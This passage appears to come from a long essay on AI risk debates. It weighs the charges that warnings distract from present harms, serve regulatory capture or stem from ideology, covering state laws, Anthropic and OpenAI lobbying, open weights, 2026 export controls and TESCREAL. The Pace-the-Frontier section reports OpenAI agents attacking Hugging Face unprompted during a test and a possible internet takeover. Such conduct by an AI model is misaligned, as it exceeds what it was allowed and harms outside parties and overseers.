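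Fourth, funders continued to support work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The last kind of evidence, a comparison with environmentalism, settled little, since it is unclear whether concern about climate change drew effort away from air pollution.

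None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. General excitement about AI could have raised interest in every kind of risk and hidden a smaller loss of attention to present harms. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so a few months of data might miss a change in their priorities.

Critics still make this claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that policy attention and funding are going to forms of governance that nobody can design until the feared machine exists. There is now better evidence, at least on laws. American states enacted 144 laws on AI in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and two, in California and New York, required safety reports from developers of frontier models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 by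 July 1, 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six restricting how health insurers use AI. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reported that Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models that same year.

Counting laws can mislead, because one broad bill may take up more of a legislature's time than a dozen narrow ones. The totals also don't show a serious loss for the critics, many of whom have studied bias longer than any other harm. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, the year Colorado drastically cut back its 2024 law. He thinks federal pressure shaped what states passed, since President Trump had ordered a campaign against burdensome state AI laws and had named child safety and data centers among the exceptions. He does not blame bills about catastrophe,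 which were also advancing slowly.

News coverage also gives the critics little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* examined 16,312 articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some negative effect of AI. About half mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems and violations of rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7%. A language model sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, but probably not enough to reverse such a large gap. Environmental damage appeared in 2%, so at least one present harm got less coverage than existential risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that socioeconomic and environmental risks, counted together, received the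 most coverage.

The recent evidence is weakest on funding. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026 that separates grants for work on present harms from those for work on existential risk.

### Where attention did compete

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had limited room on its agenda, and the British government gave most of it to catastrophe. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk had by then also come up in the White House and the European Parliament.

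The organizers said they did not mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought other international bodies and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to a climate summit that leaves out habitat loss. The comparison works for a biased hiring program in one country, but less well for misinformation, which crosses borders easily, or for data labeling, which companies often send abroad. The critics were right, at least at this event, that the time given to catastrophe left less for present harms.

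Research inside AI companies may be another case. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

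Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, but they tested neither explanation. Commercial incentives alone might be a sufficient explanation, since alignment research also makes chatbots more useful to customers, and a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may be helping someone sue it. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that developers and academics neglect addiction and the loss of skills, attributes their priorities to factors including regulation, commercial incentives and how easy a threat is to identify. It predicts that companies will prioritize discrimination because the law covers it. That may still be compatible with the decline in published research on bias, since a company can work on a problem without publishing about it.

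The results for universities in the sample further complicate the ideological explanation. Universities still published research on bias, but only 6% of their papers dealt with the same high-risk uses and problems, barely more than the companies' share.

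## The charge that warnings serve regulatory capture

Critics who call the warnings a distraction usually think that AI companies want to avoid regulation. Other critics think the companies want regulation, as long as it hurts their competitors more. They accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules made in the public's name come to serve the firms they regulate. This charge is easier to test than most because, although executives' motives can't be observed directly, anyone can check which companies a bill covers and who lobbied for it.

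### How a rule can benefit the firms it covers

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler. In a 1971 article, he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and shapes it for its own benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although people now associate it with him. ProMarket points out that he overstated his case by presenting capture as the general rule.

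The economist Sam Peltzman later took the more moderate position that a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition, according to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). American drug makers have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

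Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20% for a company with sales of $50 million. The large company may profit if the rule drives out smaller rivals, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. If the large company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, taking over the small company's sales would earn it $10 million, which covers the cost of the rule. Taking over the sales of two such rivals would leave it $10 million ahead.

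An exemption can reverse the result. If the same rule covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, the small company would pay nothing, and no company would pay more than 2% of its revenue.

Andreessen borrowed his model from Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle observed that firms have sought protection through regulation for centuries, and mentioned the London weavers who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) quotes, he wrote that industry and labor want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses. He explained that a carefully written rule can do this with public support, because citizens think its only purpose is to serve them.

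The title of Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee explains that Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' interest might not have been enough to get a law passed, but the Baptists supplied a respectable reason for it. In the dispute over AI, Geoffrey Hinton would be a Baptist, and a company that wants to keep out competitors would be a bootlegger. An executive who fears AI and also owns shares in an AI company could be both.

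Yandle's model allows for the Baptists to be right. Marc Andreessen granted this in his essay for a16z, writing that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". A company could exploit a real danger to get a rule that protects its profits. Proof that it had done so would be a good reason to rewrite the rule, but it would not be evidence that AI is safe.

### Why open-weight developers fear licensing most

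A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly sell access to closed models, whose weights they do not release, so a free model that is nearly as good threatens their business.

A licensing law could remove that threat without mentioning open models. Suppose the government licenses only developers who can monitor how people use a model, cut off anyone who misuses it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A company with a closed model can do all of this from its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of it once people have downloaded the weights. Testing requirements would make open models more expensive, but a license with these conditions would ban them. Exempting small companies would not fully solve the problem, because many startups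 build on open models from much larger companies.

The features that make open models hard to license also make them harder to keep safe. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that companies including Nvidia and Meta signed in July, acknowledges that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that openness lets more people find and fix a model's flaws, and that a world with only a few closed models would have single points of failure. A law that treats open models more strictly could therefore be a response to a real difference in risk, a favor to companies with closed models, or both.

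### The October 2023 dispute

Ng made his accusation about open-source competition in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he added that talk of extinction had become "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. He did not name any companies.

Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". This is a good defense of Hinton himself, but Ng's complaint was about companies and lobbyists, who could use a warning even from someone with nothing to gain.

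LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in a post quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture.

LeCun's complaint about scientists was different. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he accused Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of giving corporate lobbyists "ammunition". He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping people who wanted to ban open research and open models. In Yandle's terms, he was treating the three executives as bootleggers and the scientists as Baptists.

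LeCun also had an interest, because his employer, Meta, was releasing its Llama models openly and stood to lose from restrictions. The Decoder doubted that this explained his views, since a researcher of his standing could choose his employer and may have started Meta's open-source policy himself. The same argument is a reason to be careful about attributing Hassabis's or Amodei's views to their companies' interests.

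LeCun feared that a few companies would control the systems people rely on for knowledge and culture. That danger is serious whatever anyone's motives are, but how it compares with the danger of misuse depends partly on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could share his fear and still support some limits on open models.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

The charge reached the White House on October 14, 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, responded to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's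 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to impose laws on the whole country. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Hoffman, who defended the company, was a partner at a firm that had invested in it.

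A week later, Anthropic's chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said he preferred a single federal standard to separate state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, because the ban offered no federal rules in their place.

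The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's claim about startups. The argument about customers is weaker, because it applies to startups that build on Anthropic's models but not to those that compete with Anthropic by training their own. Neither point rebuts the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to raise costs for its largest rivals.

LeCun repeated the charge that November in his message to Senator Chris Murphy about Anthropic's cyberattack report. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he thought the aim was to shut out open-source competitors. But the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the incident hardly made closed models look safer. Anthropic could at least block the hackers' accounts, which nobody can do when a model runs on the attackers' own computers.

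Sacks had left his White House post by August 2026, when he repeated the accusation. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), he predicted that a regulator would make AI models wait in long queues for approval while China pressed ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

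The restaurant comparison shows that regulation need not destroy competition, but opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Amodei himself said that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the industry. This concentration makes capture harder to detect, because a few companies might dominate AI with or without new rules.

### What companies did about actual bills

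If frontier companies were warning the public to get rules that protect them, one would expect them to support such rules when legislators proposed them. Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 fits this best. He suggested a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Open-weight developers feared this kind of rule, and the proposal came from the head of the company then leading the field.

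But a week later OpenAI's leaders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. This exemption would have protected most startups, but not an open-weight developer that caught up with OpenAI. Time reported the following month that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. The two positions are consistent with a company that prefers rules for future systems to rules for the products it already sells. By May 2025 Altman had turned against his own licensing proposal and told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

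Two California bills provided further tests of the charge. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is less demanding and mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

| Bill | Who had the main duties | Companies in favor | Companies against |
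|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |

Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also said that California should probably pass SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whom LeCun had accused of helping OpenAI's and Google's lobbyists, supported the bill, while both companies opposed it.

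OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's charge. The bill would have exempted nearly all small companies, but open-weight developers complained bitterly about it, partly because early drafts required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators later limited this requirement to copies still under the developer's control. A company that wanted to use fear of catastrophe against open models would hardly have found a better opportunity. Critics can reply, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI wanted federal rules that it could influence more easily, and OpenAI did say it preferred federal legislation. But if supporting a bill and opposing it both count as signs of capture, nothing a company does could count against the charge.

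Anthropic's behavior is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern. It asked for changes that made SB 1047 less demanding, and Amodei told Newsom only afterward that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company seeking an easy rule would do this, and so would one that thought the original bill was badly written. Anthropic was already publishing its safety protocols when SB 53 came up, so the law added little to its costs and somewhat more to those of any competitor that wasn't publishing its own. But a company that sincerely believed in publishing them would also want the law to require it.

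Amodei slightly exaggerated the exemption in SB 53. Smaller companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold are exempt from the main duties but still have to report some information. Few small companies can afford to train such a model, so the law does little to protect large companies from startups. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI's would do neither, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

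Most political spending on AI has gone toward resisting regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Donors concerned about AI risk have also paid for policy staff.

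Anthropic's gift fits the charge of capture, but a company worried about AI's dangers would be just as likely to make it. Brockman's spending fits Stigler's general point that industries use politics to get the rules they want, since an AI company may profit more from weak rules than from strict ones, but it does not fit the theory that OpenAI uses fear to get strict rules. Investors who campaign against regulation have as much reason to influence the government as companies that campaign for it.

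### The fight over open weights in 2026

In July 2026, US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios observed that companies with closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Ng and LeCun had described this situation in 2023.

The industry then divided in a way that their theory does not predict. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Opposing restrictions on open models, as the letter did, suited their business, just as warnings about open models suited OpenAI's. But within days OpenAI and Google also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline, which left it alone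 in defending a business model that all three companies still relied on.

Amodei explained his refusal in a statement for Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He wanted mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models, with an exemption for less capable ones. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense could take years.

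This position is much less self-serving than calling for a ban, but it could still protect Anthropic. An open model that failed the tests because its developer could not monitor or recall it would in effect be banned. Whether this would be capture depends on what the tests measure and who writes them. Amodei said that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and that nobody should decide this beforehand.

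### The government's order against Anthropic

The strictest federal action against an AI company so far targeted the company that had asked most loudly for regulation. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards.

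In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quoted an official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to security concerns about Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". It said that a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards had apparently triggered the decision, and that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

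Two weeks after the president's June executive order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman described as "bad news". Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies now needed permission to release their best models, even though the order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

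These events count strongly against the idea that Anthropic had captured its regulator. A captured agency would not normally take its patron's best products off the market. The government's framework for frontier models also left out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so the closed companies faced more control than the open developers whom LeCun expected the rules to crush. But the order does not show what Anthropic had hoped for when it proposed a regulator for advanced models similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. The company could still have wanted rules that would help it, even though it didn't get them.

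The new system could still lead to another kind of capture. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework, so even which models it covered was unclear. When officials approve products in private, a company can gain more from good relations with the White House than from safe models. Conner warned that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. makes this worry understandable, but OpenAI had to wait for approval too, and there is no public evidence that the money influenced any decision.

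### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei asked for much more than safety tests, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. He thought a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

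He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a hostile essay by the blogger Rod Trent (2026). Trent wrote that slowing frontier AI development sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat".

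The second step gives critics their best evidence. When competitors agree to limit how fast they improve their products, they may be forming a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He also wrote that the plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the agreement would also make sense if the danger is real and no company can slow down alone without losing to a less careful one.

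Whether a limit would favor Anthropic depends on its form. If every company had to improve at the same slow rate, Anthropic would keep its lead, but if companies had to stop at a fixed level of capability, others could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up from November, called for laws with "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The support of Anthropic's rivals suggests that they did not expect the plan to help Anthropic at their expense, though it would also make sense if the leading companies hoped to protect themselves from everyone else. Support came from employees as well as executives. In July, as Willison (2026) reported, 1,324 employees of frontier companies had signed a public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

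Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, made the most careful criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that he believed Amodei was sincere, but that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He concentrated on the first step. He argued that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Outside evaluators at an AI company, he argued, would either be paid its enormous salaries by people invested in its success, or earn a fraction of what the staff around them earned and eventually apply for jobs there. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

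The objection about salaries is strong and does not depend on Amodei's motives. Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic adopted the first step voluntarily, but the essay also called on governments to require it of other frontier companies, and the November follow-up proposed legislation.

Karpf and Sacks both accused Anthropic of shaping regulation to suit itself, but they wanted opposite remedies. Sacks feared rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily follow them, and opposed creating a regulator. Karpf thought the rules would be too weak to restrain Anthropic at all, and wanted the government to write and enforce tougher ones, for instance by having the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for harm their products cause. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, Sacks's remedy would prevent one kind of capture but leave the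 danger in place, while Karpf's could reduce both capture and the danger.

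## The charge that AI risk is an ideology or a cult

David Sacks and Dave Karpf thought that Anthropic's proposals served its interests. Other critics think people who warn of AI risk are sincere, but believe what they say because they have absorbed a worldview. Evidence of sincerity does not answer this charge, because true believers also give up money and jobs for a cause. The most influential version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL and argued that these movements drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task.

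### The TESCREAL paper

Torres used to be a longtermist. Gebru had distrusted effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, since hearing about it more than ten years earlier. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a 2023 conversation, they explain that they invented the acronym TESCREAL for convenience, because they kept interrupting their draft to explain that someone such as Nick Bostrom belonged to several overlapping movements. The journal *First Monday* published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in April 2024.

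| Movement | Central idea | Prominent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan should expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a sudden break in history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
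| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Toby Ord |

Gebru and Torres trace all seven to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its supporters encouraged some people to have children and tried to prevent others from doing so. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing human traits within one generation. The main link between them is transhumanism, which the biologist Julian Huxley promoted in 1957, two years before he became president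 of the British Eugenics Society.

The paper also claims that old prejudices survived. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, gives examples. In 1996, leading figures on an Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an average IQ. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence many scholars consider racist.

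Bostrom is the strongest evidence that the groups share people. He was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the main EA organization. Money also connects the groups. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, which later became known for warning about AI, and was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Some links are much weaker. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety under xAI, Elon Musk's company, because the center's director advises xAI.

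Gebru and Torres then argue that the goal of AGI makes AI less safe. Engineers can test a product when they know what it is for, but nobody can design an adequate test for a system that is supposed to do everything. In 2022, Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarize papers and solve math problems, among many other tasks, then withdrew the public demo after three days because users had gotten it to generate authoritative-sounding nonsense. General systems also need a great deal of energy and huge datasets that their makers barely understand.

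Gebru and Torres argue that a company that says it is protecting humanity from a future machine can call itself an AI safety organization while it sells products nobody can test and gathers power for itself. They recommend that developers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

The recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics, since people can accept that developers should not release what they can't test without knowing that history. Many people who warn of AI risk would also welcome it, because a program that only translates Amharic is unlikely to cause the catastrophe they fear.

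### Builders and the people who fear them

The paper mainly criticizes the race to build AGI, so its criticism covers most of the builders as well as many of the people who warn about them. Jaiswal's summary lists Sam Altman, Musk and Marc Andreessen alongside Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to AI safety. Torres thinks accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, and the people they call "doomers" differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In a comment quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, Torres calls the visions of the future held by accelerationists and effective altruists "more or less identical".

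Investors who make the charge don't apply it to the people building AI. Andreessen called those who fear AI an apocalyptic cult, although Gebru and Torres would put him in the same ideological bundle. He did not seem to mind their label. Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

Hostility to effective altruism has since spread into the American government. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Seven months earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In Germany, the free-market Friedrich Naumann Foundation has argued that the debate on existential risk "did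 not arise organically" and that its ideological foundations include transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism.

Critics of the industry use the same language for different purposes. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA "a dangerous cult" and fears that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring EA billions of dollars. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies the word mostly to optimists, who believe that superintelligence is near and will solve humanity's problems. She says SpaceX used this belief to sell its shares. A government that dislikes Anthropic's caution and a philosopher who dislikes its ambition can both call its beliefs a cult, which suggests that people use the word more to express disapproval than to describe a belief.

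*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay on the rationalist community, makes a more specific accusation. Duncan, a software engineer, describes abusive experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy, and argues that this history matters because the community's alumni now want the public to trust them about AI. That is a fair reason to check their claims and to be careful about giving them power over other people. But the essay begins with Jacob Coxon's resignation, which raised questions about what AI companies are building, and examining the sexual politics of a group in Berkeley can't answer those questions.

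### Factions and hidden assumptions

Some writers have described the worldviews in the debate without calling anyone a cultist. *AI Risks*, a New York Times essay by Schneier and Sanders (2023), divided the participants into three factions. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" want to fix present harms, and "warriors" worry about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders thought readers could partly infer each faction's motives from the words it used, such as "safety", "ethics" or "security". They mostly agreed with the reformers.

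Distinguishing the factions is useful because people often mean different things by "safety". But the essay also shows how easily describing a faction becomes an argument by association. It counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as doomsayers, then moves on to effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried and Musk's reported wish that intelligent people should have more children. One reader commented on the essay that Musk's opinions on other subjects had nothing to do with AI risk. Schneier and Sanders also disputed the danger, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course.

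Other scholars study warnings about AI as a kind of public speech. Some borrow from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people honestly trying to reach agreement claim that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by accepted norms. Critics who apply these tests to warnings about superintelligence conclude that the warnings fail all three. They argue that nobody can build a mind by copying the physical workings of a brain, that executives profit from the warnings, and that longtermism depends on a utilitarian ethics many people reject.

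These critics test whether speakers are sincere, though they admit that they can't observe what a speaker privately believes. Their argument about minds does concern the danger, but it is mostly about consciousness and understanding, and a system that plans better than people do could be dangerous without either.

### Shared ancestors and shared beliefs

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym in June 2023, before the paper appeared. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that it lumps together movements with incompatible principles and overlooks a long left-wing tradition of hope about technology. They criticized it again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

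"Conspiracy theory" is too harsh a label, because Gebru and Torres describe overlapping friendships, employers and donors, most of them public, and accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. But Hughes and Sennesh are right about the incompatible principles. The Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future with little help from governments. Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, now supports an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop advanced AI in violation of it.

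Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, makes a subtler version of this objection in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and the right to criticize rulers, and could reasonably call them all liberal democrats. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly share some premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future, so the acronym is useful to outsiders. But outsiders cannot tell from "TESCREAL" whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it, just as the peasant could not tell from "liberal democrat" which party wants to raise taxes.

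Brennan adds that people often accept one idea in the bundle without the rest. Some effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman, while others try to prevent pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

The argument from ancestry would also discredit too much. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody thinks wildlife conservation is eugenic. Galton developed regression, a statistical method that AI researchers use constantly, including those who study bias. To show that a prejudice survived, critics need evidence about living people. Gebru and Torres have some, such as the mailing list and the scoring system. This evidence supports a serious criticism of the people involved, but not of Hinton or Stuart Russell, who had nothing to do with the list or the scoring system.

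In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) connect the idea of general intelligence to the history of IQ testing and race science, an inheritance that could affect the argument for AI risk itself. But the argument requires only that a system be better than people at gaining and keeping control, as the reply to Kevin Kelly showed. It would have a real weakness if it had to rank every mind on a single scale, with superintelligence at the top.

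### Whether the origin of the belief matters

Tracing concern about AI risk to these movements, however accurately, would not refute any of the five premises. The movements also don't explain every warning. Turing and Wiener issued warnings before the Extropians, the rationalists or the effective altruists existed. Hinton and Bengio spent most of their careers building neural networks before they became prominent advocates on AI risk. Many researchers with no known connection to these movements have said in surveys that they take the risk seriously, although some of them may have got the concern from Bostrom.

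The critics' ideas have a history too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's talk of apocalypse and utopia to early and mid-twentieth-century Christian theology. That may be accurate as intellectual history, but it doesn't refute the TESCREAL paper, just as Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society doesn't refute the case for AI risk.

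Brennan makes a similar mistake. After defending longtermists against guilt by association, Brennan concludes that Torres's criticism comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", based on older articles in which Torres called for an end to economic growth and perhaps to innovation. Those articles may be wrong, but someone who loves technology could make every criticism in the TESCREAL paper.

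Two books from 2025 try to give a reason to think the beliefs are false, which a genealogy of them does not. In *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that turns every problem into a technical one, promises endless growth and offers an escape from death. He argues that much of it is bad science. He says, for example, that Mars is a terrible place to live and that the exponential trends Kurzweil relies on always end.

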